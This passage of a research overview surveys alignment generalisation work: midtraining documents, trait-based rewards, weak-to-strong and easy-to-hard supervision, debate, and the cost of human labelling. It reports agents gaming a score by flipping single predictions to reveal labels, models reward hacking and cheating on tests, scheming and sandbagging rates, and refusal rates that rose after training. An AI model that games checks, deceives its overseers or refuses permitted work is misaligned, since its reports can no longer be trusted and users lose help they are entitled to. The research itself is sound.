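Reinforcement learning gives more mixed results. The benefits of Kutasov and colleagues' documents lasted through it, but the harmlessness tasks used in that training push the model in the same direction as the documents. Training that rewards finishing tasks is a harder test. When Baines and colleagues trained on ambiguous tasks with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, the charter documents made only an 8% difference to the choices of a model that did not reason first, compared with 34% after imitation.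 When the model did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Baines and colleagues also summarise a study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, in which the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training and the documents did not clearly improve behaviour on more realistic tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not prevent the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the task. Flawed rewards can apparently undo much of what the documents taught. This does not contradict Anthropic's results, since Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack.

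### Rewarding traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI put the principles into the reward. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, accepting correction and fairness, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes, and a small, reversible change meets the criteria better than updating every robot.

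They replaced 5% of the model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations, and compared the result with a model trained on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had built separately. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it was significantly worse on 3. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

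Some of the tests concerned health, which was also among the training domains. To check how far the traits carried over, the researchers trained two more models:

| Domains in the 5% | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 10 health and mental-health tests | 9 improved, 7 significantly |
| All except health and science | Health and mental-health tests | Similar gains |
| Health only | 19 tests outside health | 17 improved, 14 significantly, 1 significantly worse |

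The most striking result came from training only on conversations about health, which made the model less likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its 3.7-point gain on a general test of misalignment was too small to rule out chance. Good behaviour learned in one domain seems to have spread widely, as research on emergent misalignment had shown a bad habit can.

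Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven. Suitable prompts were therefore not enough without a reward that specified good behaviour, and rewarding instruction following did not also teach honesty or caution.

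The reverse effect was small too. Training on the traits changed the score on an instruction-following test from 0.164 to 0.176, well within the margin of error. The training did not harm the model's ability in science, mathematics or programming.

The trained model was also harder to corrupt. Prompting it to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average score on five health tests by 0.119, compared with 0.251 for the ordinary model. It also degraded less after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but that comparison was with a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

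### What the tests may miss

How much evidence 53 tests provide depends on what they have in common. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found an average correlation between tests of 0.107, so a model's rank on one test predicts very little about its rank on another. The correlation fell to 0.063 after they controlled for differences in general ability.

Such a weak correlation makes it risky to judge alignment from a few tests. The scores could still share a cause, because released models differ in many ways at once, which could hide it, and training on the traits raised most scores together. The researchers suggest that a programming test and a truthfulness test may both depend on honesty. If so, the outside tests are more like the training data than they look. The researchers accept this as a limitation but also see it as part of their hypothesis.

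A model could also behave better only because it recognises a test. To check this, the researchers looked at the 16 tests built from real users' data. The trained model did better on 14, with an average gain of 3.6 points. Based on the overall figures, the average gain on the other 37 tests was about 11.5 points. Test recognition may explain some of this difference, though the tests based on real use might leave less room for improvement. The 3.6-point gain is the safer guide to what users would notice.

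Refusals also explain some of the improvement. The share of requests that the model refused rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared scores on 20 tests using only prompts that neither model had refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of them, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of that average came from the seven tests that measured traits used in training, where the mean gain was 0.20, compared with 0.06 on the other 13.

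Trait training can reduce a bad behaviour it did not specifically target and still leave much of it in place. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested for scheming, in which a model appears cooperative while secretly pursuing another goal, for example by doing badly on purpose. They used two tests from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). The trait training did not specifically teach good behaviour with tools, but deceptive tool use still fell from 91.3% to 67.8% of test cases.

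On the other test, scheming fell from 68.0% to 39.4%. But among prompts that neither model refused, the scores were almost identical, at 0.549 before and 0.551 after, so the improvement seems to come mostly from requests that at least one model refused. Refusing may be the right response to some of these requests, but it does not show that the model has learned to act honestly on the requests it accepts.

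## Tasks that people cannot judge reliably

A developer who leaves a task unlabelled to save money can still pay someone to check how well the model has generalised to it. For other tasks, paying people doesn't help because their labels would be wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run.

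*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the worst cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, though it may still be easy to judge, like deciding whether a picture contains a bus. It is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. For example, most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, so asking more of them would have produced the same answer.

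Suppose each labeller is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of five labellers is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost always right. If the labellers instead share a misconception that affects 30% of the questions, the majority is wrong on those questions no matter how many people vote.

Developers have two main options for tasks that people cannot judge reliably. They can train a model on tasks that people can judge and rely on that training to generalise to the hard ones, or they can use scalable oversight to help people judge the hard tasks.

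### Training on easier questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much easy examples help a model with hard questions. They mostly used Llama 2 70B and put ten or fewer worked examples in the prompt. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

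All three terms are accuracy on hard questions, after the model has seen easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If it scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones.

Hase and colleagues report that easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100%:

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard questions | SGR | 95% margin of error |
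|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 points |
| Science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% | ±59 points |
| General knowledge | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% | ±93 points |
| Mathematics word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 points |

Only the school science figure is at all precise. For the college and general-knowledge questions, the results don't quite rule out that the easy examples had no effect. The margins of error are wide partly because the gap to recover was small. On the high-school and college questions together, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%.

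Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, so they must have brought out knowledge it already had. Hase and colleagues also tried trivially simple questions in the same format and concluded that showing the model the format did not explain the results. Transfer weakened when the examples were much easier than the test. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, while third-grade examples recovered 57%.

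Easy examples can even be the better choice if hard ones have more mistakes in their labels. In one experiment, easy examples gave better results on hard questions than hard examples did when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since people who have a PhD or are studying for one can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong.

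In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model can also generalise from easy problems to hard ones. They expected it to generalise better than the policy, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They trained reward models on competition mathematics problems from levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5.

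The reward models were good at choosing among finished solutions. In a similar programming experiment, a model with 34 billion parameters fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems when it gave a single answer, and 10.7% when a reward model trained only on introductory problems chose the best of 16 answers.

Reinforcement learning produced much smaller gains on hard problems. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

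| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on levels 1–3 with known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| The same demonstrations, then reinforcement learning on all levels with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The gain on hard problems was 1.1 points, or about three more correct answers on the test's roughly 260 hard problems. With a different set of demonstrations, the gain was 2.7 points. When Sun and colleagues used DPO with the reward model on all levels, accuracy on the hard problems fell to 10.7%.

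They also chose not to report a measure like SGR, because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on every level. For example, models fine-tuned on demonstrations from all five levels scored 13.7% on the hard problems, compared with 14.9% for models fine-tuned on only the easy levels.

The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their scores matter little. The studies are still useful evidence that correct labels on easy questions can improve answers to harder ones.

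### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People who supervise a task they don't fully understand will give some wrong labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI simulated this by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
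3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Its score is the strong ceiling.

If the student does better than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

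Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 60%. But if the large model would have scored 70% from a simple prompt, without any labels, the weak labels added only 2 of the 10 points still available. A high PGR may therefore partly reflect what the large model could do anyway, which is why Hase and colleagues start their measure from the unsupervised model.

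Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models:

| Task | PGR from fine-tuning on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
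| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the responses, without the preferences |

The largest improvement came from the confidence method, which lets the student's predictions differ from labels it rates as unlikely. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in ability. It presumably also reinforces the student's confident mistakes.

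The poor result for reward models matters most for instruction following. If the human labels are unreliable and the reward model recovers only a tenth of the gap, it will pass most of the supervisors' limitations on to the policy. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models with superhuman abilities. First training the models to predict the text of the responses raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, but most of the gap remained.

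Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, a student often improved early in training and then got worse as it learned to reproduce the errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 points for reward models, but finding that moment required the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds that similarly suggest that the supervisor must generalise well and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

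More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes. This may not hold for human supervisors. Language models get little training in predicting the errors of small models, but they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may easily reproduce human errors. A model that has learned to give the answer a labeller would give, like the human simulator in the vault example, would recover none of the gap.

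Burns and colleagues say their results may also be too optimistic because their large models had probably seen many similar questions, and people's answers to them, in pretraining. Nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability, so a model's knowledge of them may be harder to bring out. The experiments also did not test whether a reward model trained on weak labels would withstand reinforcement learning.

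### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. But a human expert may have to judge unfamiliar cases, like a radiologist reading scans from a new type of machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by training a supervisor on ordinary photographs and having it label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative.

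One study trained several weak supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student began with examples on which all the supervisors agreed. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor, without being told which one was best. In a test where the supervisors had learned to judge helpfulness but had to label harmlessness, the method did 33% better than the best alternative.

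This should work well when some supervisors understand the new task better than others. It protects less against a misconception they all share, because the examples they all agree on will include the shared mistakes.

### AI agents that research the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

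The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on programming. The researchers then tried one of the better methods, which had reached 0.78 on the chat data, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's knowledge.

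The 0.97 also depended on feedback that a real supervisor would lack. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, which can be calculated only by someone who knows the right answers. Some agents also used tricks that the researchers had not predicted. Some changed their prediction for a single example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On programming problems, some ran the code to find out whether it worked, bypassing both the supervisor and the student.

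This is good evidence that agents can make fast progress on a problem when someone can score the result, but much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can score. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents make progress on those tasks too.

### Why transfer is hard to measure

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this last step is the difficult one. They consider a plan in which AI agents do alignment research, and each generation of agents helps decide whether the next is safe. Even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments. If training rewards research that looks right to people, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people are least likely to notice.

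The task that the developer wants done is the true task, and the easier one used in training is the training proxy. In one of their examples, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Relying on the proxy requires three claims to be true:

- A model that predicts the test results well also designs good experiments.
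- This remains so when the model moves from training to real use.
- The model's performance itself also survives that move.

They worry less about the move to real use, because developers can keep training on data from deployment. But that only helps if someone can score the new data, so it can't fix a poor proxy. A model trained on flawed honesty tests may just become good at predicting those tests.

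The link between the proxy and the true task is the main problem. Suppose that reviewers assess a model's answers to 100 research questions, and that they all hold the same false belief about 20 of them:

| Model | Correct answers | Answers the reviewers mark as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every question correctly | 100 | 80 |
| Gives the answers the reviewers believe | 80 | 100 |

A developer who relied on the reviewers would choose the worse model and conclude that the better one had generalised badly. This is the familiar problem of two rules that fit the same labels, but now the test has the same flaw as the training data.

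Bowkis and colleagues also doubt the view, which they associate with Dario Amodei, that broad reinforcement learning will generalise to tasks people cannot judge reliably. Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can judge writing fairly reliably and so can train models on it directly.

### Do the easy-to-hard results answer the argument?

All the easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong experiments used questions with known answers. Hase and colleagues found that easy examples recovered 97% of the gap on college questions, which they could measure only because they had the answers. They acknowledge that their results may not apply where almost no amount of human effort can produce reliable labels, as with unsolved scientific questions.

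The easy and hard questions also had much in common. High-school and college physics questions both have a single correct answer, often chosen from a list of four. But predicting the result of an honesty test and designing a better test are different kinds of work, so the proxy could fail even if the model handles harder tasks well.

Still, the results are some evidence against the pessimistic view. If easy labels keep helping right up to the hardest questions that people can check, they might also help on questions beyond that limit. But the benefit could stop there, because pretraining text no longer contains good answers and human labels become systematically wrong.

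Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would get closer to the limit. Researchers could use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and test how well a model does when only non-experts supervise it. They could also use research projects completed after the model's training data ends, so that the results are known but the model can't have read them. Using such projects would also address another weakness of the easy-to-hard studies, since Hase and colleagues could not rule out that Llama 2 had seen their test questions in pretraining.

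Such experiments could show that a proxy is bad but can't fully show that it is good. Someone must still decide whether the test is similar enough to the true task, and nobody can score that decision either.

### Using oversight to check generalisation

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a training proxy. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it without testing, which is a long way off. Or they could find better ways to evaluate the true task, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

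One approach is to break the task into parts that people can judge. A person who can't assess a 300-page report may be able to check each calculation and citation. Debate can reduce the number of parts a person has to check. One AI system defends an answer, and another attacks the weakest step it can find. In a 1,000-line argument, the judge might need to examine only the one line in dispute, provided that the attacker can find the flaw.

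A developer could use these methods to train a model directly on the true task, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that it may be more efficient to train on a proxy and use oversight only to verify that the performance has transferred. Reinforcement learning needs many scores, while a check might need only a few hundred. For example, if a model fails on at least 1% of tasks, a random sample of 300 has at most a 5% chance of containing no failures.

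Keeping oversight out of training also makes a debate judge's verdict more informative. A policy trained against the judge learns to produce whatever convinces it, including errors the judge tends to miss, whereas a policy trained on a different signal has not learned to do this. Developers would lose some of this benefit if they tried many proxies and kept the one the judge rated highest, much as Wen and colleagues' agents learned from repeated scores.

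All this assumes that the judge is usually right, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt. Some parts of a task will still require difficult judgement. For example, if an experiment finds that a small model trained to deceive people can be caught, someone must still judge how far that result applies to a much larger model. Experts may disagree on such questions, yet the main proposals for debate and similar methods assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly. Breaking up a task helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

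The other difficulty is combining the parts into an overall judgment. Ten papers might each conclude that a model is safe, and each might have a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. An overall assessment that treats the papers as independent can therefore be far too confident, even when every paper is sound by its own standards. Debate is poorly suited to catching this error because it works by finding a faulty step, and here no single step is faulty.

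This objection is strongest for overall judgements of safety, which combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. It matters less for a summary of a long contract, where a person can compare each sentence with the relevant clause and look for clauses the summary omits. Large programs fall in between, because functions that work separately can still fail together.

Bowkis and colleagues propose research on both problems. One idea is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time to check. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and its accuracy would show how much information the first agent had kept.

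### Combining the two approaches

Jan Leike co-wrote both the paper by Burns and colleagues and the later one by Wen and colleagues. The earlier paper gives a more optimistic view of how scalable oversight and generalisation fit together. It describes them as complementary, with scalable oversight improving the labels that a weak supervisor can give and generalisation letting the student do better than those labels.

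AI assistance for supervisors and students' ability to outperform their supervisors could reinforce each other. On language tasks, students recovered more of the gap between their supervisor's performance and the strong ceiling when the supervisor was better. Suppose the ceiling is 90% and an unaided supervisor scores 60%. If the student recovers 30% of the gap, it reaches 69%. If AI assistance raises the supervisor to 75% and the student then recovers 50% of the smaller gap, it reaches 82.5%. Imperfect oversight could therefore still be useful, because the supervisor doesn't have to match the student.

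Burns and colleagues also look for signs of good generalisation that can be checked without knowing the correct answers. For example, a model that has learned the intended task should answer related questions consistently and disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. One of the best methods found by Wen and colleagues' agents, with a PGR of 0.93, used this kind of signal, favouring students that gave the same verdict when the two responses swapped places. Consistency can expose a bad proxy even when nobody knows the answers, but a model that consistently repeats what people believe would pass many of the same checks.

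The Institute's objection still applies under the optimistic view. If every supervisor shares a false belief, AI assistance has to correct it before the labels improve, and the developer still needs a way to tell whether it has. But oversight has to meet a lower standard under that view, since a method that catches only some errors can still give the student better labels.

There is little direct evidence so far that the combination works. Wen and colleagues tuned four methods by hand, one of which trained the strong student to write critiques to help the weak supervisor judge. None of the four recovered more than 23% of the gap on the chat data. But the student had only 4 billion parameters, and a more capable model might write more useful critiques.

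## What human supervision costs and where it is still needed

Better oversight methods make each human judgement go further, but somebody still has to pay people to make the judgements. Ouyang and colleagues thought generalisation was important because it avoids some of this expense. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Users ask a general-purpose model for far more kinds of task than its developers can afford to label.
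2. A model follows instructions on a kind of task only if people labelled tasks of that kind, or if training on other tasks carries over.
3. Training on other tasks often does carry over.
4. Developers can therefore build a broadly useful model while labelling only some kinds of task.

The conclusion follows, but it covers only training. Developers also need people to check how the finished model behaves and to validate the AI graders that stand in for human judges by comparing a sample of the graders' verdicts with human ones.

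Generalisation directly reduces the need for training labels, but developers still have to find out which tasks it extends to, so people have more to check when a model can attempt more kinds of task. They could check fewer if success on one kind of task reliably predicted success on another, but Jagadeesh and colleagues found only weak correlations between alignment tests. Validating graders is no easier, because a grader that agrees with people about English essays may still misjudge Welsh contracts.

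### The price of a judgement

Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model added less than 2% to the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations per second.

These figures leave out labour. Ouyang and colleagues write that their data and computing together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost, but they don't say what they paid the labellers. If ranking the responses to one prompt took ten minutes, the 33,207 prompts would have taken about 5,500 hours, or roughly 140 hours for each of the 40 or so labellers. That isn't a prohibitive amount of work, but cost still limited quality, because the researchers paid for only one labeller's opinion on most comparisons.

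Many of today's labellers are doctors, lawyers and engineers. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency physician who asks a model questions as both a patient and a doctor would, then corrects answers that are misleading or alarmist. She works through Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor paid its experts an average of $95 an hour in late 2025, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. ForkLog reports that about 20% of contractors at Labelbox, a competitor, earn more than $90 an hour.

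Developers also buy environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent can practise, and tasks to go with them. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter around the start of 2026, asked 18 people in the business about prices. For China, Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives prices for recordings of people using software:

| What the developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| An hour of an expert's time | $95 on average at Mercor |
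| A record of one user's actions | 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–440) |
| A record of a complete piece of office work | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) |
| One training task with a grader | $200–2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| A replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| A replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

AI labels are far cheaper than human labels. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, assumes a price of $15 per million tokens. At that price, a judgment that takes an AI grader 5,000 tokens costs 7.5 cents. Ten minutes of an expert's time at $95 an hour costs about $16, roughly 200 times as much.

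Having people supervise every task is still prohibitively expensive if that means supervising every response. If a chatbot answers 100 million requests a day, spending one minute on each would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour days.

Supervising every kind of task is more affordable. At $16 each, 1,000 judgements on each of 1,000 kinds of task would cost about $16 million, which a large developer could easily afford. But the number of kinds grows quickly when tasks vary in several ways at once. Thirty languages, fifty subjects and twenty sets of tools make 30,000 combinations, and labels for all of them would cost about $475 million. Generalisation saves the most money when it removes the need to label across a whole dimension. If instruction following carries over between languages, for example, the developer needs labels for only the 1,000 combinations of subject and tools,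 which would cost about $16 million.

### What developers spend

Estimates of total spending are rough. *Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, puts it at over $10 billion for that year, mostly from about five companies, but warns that there are no good statistics. Gold cites a PitchBook analyst's estimate that the industry is worth at least $17 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the difference between them can't be read as growth.

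The suppliers' revenues are better documented. Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Sacra's *Mercor* (2026) estimates that the company's annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October. The Information reports that annualized revenue from AI training at Handshake, another supplier, rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion about three months later.

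Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). At $95 an hour, its revenue for the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 4.3 million hours of work. That is nearly 800 times the estimate above for InstructGPT's rankings, and it covers only one supplier over six months, although the work was shared among several developers. Generalisation may have reduced the labour needed for each ability, but developers have responded by training for many more abilities.

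Figures for individual developers are less certain. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The investment firm Wing VC estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends only tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Both Anthropic figures could be right, because the first is a plan under discussion and the second covers only some outside suppliers. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

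Computing still costs much more overall. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Barber and Denain also expect compute spending to far exceed spending on environments. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by the Substack author ddkang, seems to conclude the opposite, but it compares human data only with the marginal compute for training. A developer's total compute spending also includes failed experiments and, in Anthropic's case, presumably serving customers. Human data can therefore be a large part of the cost of one training run but a small part of the company's budget.

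### Does the spending show that training generalises poorly?

If a few tasks could teach a model to handle the rest, it seems odd to buy a replica of Slack for $300,000. Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. (Labelbox, which sells environments, sponsored the episode.)

Paraphrasing the computer scientist Rich Sutton, Patel objected that a system that learned as people do would not need custom environments to learn Excel or a web browser, so the need for them suggests that developers are scaling up the wrong thing. Speaking for himself, he added that some companies seem to exist to teach models particular products, and said, "It's confusing to me why there's so much emphasis on that" if agents can already learn on the fly or soon will.

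Amodei answered that Anthropic wants data from many environments "because we want to generalize", not to teach every possible skill. He compared this with pretraining, where GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly. After training on a broad range of web pages, GPT-2 could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, although it had never seen that exact task. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as it expands from mathematics competitions to code and many other tasks. He conceded that models need far more data than people do and called this a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

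Spending doesn't settle the dispute, because developers would buy many environments whether each one taught only its own skill or variety made training generalise. Their choice of environments is slightly more informative. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and a researcher wanted tasks that build on common skills. These preferences make sense if buyers expect some transfer. But the fastest growth is in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which a developer would buy if it had to train directly on whatever customers pay for.

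The experiments on agents partly support both men's views. Skill at terminal tasks carried over well to untrained domains, as Amodei would expect. It carried over much less well from one harness to another, which suggests that developers need to pay for several settings.

Amodei's comparison with pretraining also leaves out the cost. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had already written, but somebody has to build each new environment. Even if he is right that variety will produce generalisation, that variety will be much more expensive than it was in pretraining.

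A better test would be to train one model with the Slack replica and another without it, then compare them on office software that neither was trained on. Huxiu reports that model developers in China have begun to run ablations, experiments that leave out part of the training data, to find out whether their purchases are worth the money. An ablation that measured only performance on Slack would not help, because Patel and Amodei would both expect the replica to improve that performance.

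Patel also suggested that the emphasis on tasks with checkable answers shows a lack of faith in generalisation. Amodei replied, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He was less certain about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. It is hard to tell whether he is right about tasks that people can't judge reliably.

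### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a model fails a fraction p of the time on some kind of task. If people check n independent random samples, the chance that they find no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, known as the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

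The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 300 checks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To get the same assurance separately for 1,000 kinds of task, people would need to do 300,000 checks, about nine times the number of prompts that InstructGPT's labellers ranked. The difference in work is less than ninefold, because the labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt.

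If each check takes half an hour and an expert costs $95 an hour, the costs for 1,000 kinds of task are:

| Failure rate to rule out | Checks per kind of task | Checks in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 300,000 | $14 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million | $140 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 million | $1.4 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 million | $14 billion |

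A large developer can easily afford to check a thousand kinds of task for common failures. Ruling out rare failures this way soon becomes impractical, and each new model needs its own checks.

The table also assumes that the samples are random and independent, that the model behaves in the test as it does in use, and that the checker recognises every failure. If checkers notice only 70% of failures, it takes about 430 clean checks instead of 300 to reach the 1% bound. If all the checkers share a misconception that hides a certain kind of failure, they will miss that kind of failure however many checks they do.

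The checks also have to find no failures. With one failure, reaching the same bound takes about 470 checks. The 95% confidence applies to each kind of task separately. If the model failed 1% of the time on all 1,000 kinds, about 49 of them would still pass 300 checks without a failure. Being 95% confident about every kind at once takes almost 1,000 checks per kind, or nearly a million in total.

Published tests are often much smaller than this for any one kind of work. According to SemiAnalysis, experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped create OpenAI's GDPval, which has more than 1,000 tasks across 44 occupations. That is about 23 tasks per occupation, and a model that passed all 23 could still fail as often as 12% of the time in that occupation.

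An option that takes less human work is to check one random sample of all user requests. If 300 checks find no failures, the overall failure rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. But a kind of task that makes up 0.1% of use has a 74% chance of not appearing in the sample, so the model could fail at it every time without anyone noticing. Checkers therefore have to sample unusual kinds of task separately.

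### Using AI graders to check more

An AI grader can check far more responses than people can, but its errors limit how much we can learn from the extra checks. Suppose a grader reads 100,000 responses and flags 500 as failures, and people confirm all 500. They then check 300 of the responses it passed and find no failures. Up to 1% of the passed responses could still be failures, which is almost 1,000 more, so the true total could be about three times what the grader flagged.

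To get a tighter bound, people could check more of the passed responses, or they could measure how many failures the grader misses by giving it responses they already know are bad. If it catches 300 out of 300, it probably misses less than 1% of failures like those. The 500 failures it found would then be nearly all the failures there are, and the developer would have learned far more from 300 human judgements than before. This works only if the planted failures resemble the real ones, so the developer is again relying on generalisation, this time by the grader.

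Comparing AI judges with human judges can reveal differences that a developer who saw only the AI scores would miss. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), AI judges scored most of the results, and people scored some of the finished websites. For websites built with the ordinary method, the average score was 0.338 from the AI judge and 0.453 from people. People scored only websites that ran successfully, which probably explains part of the gap.

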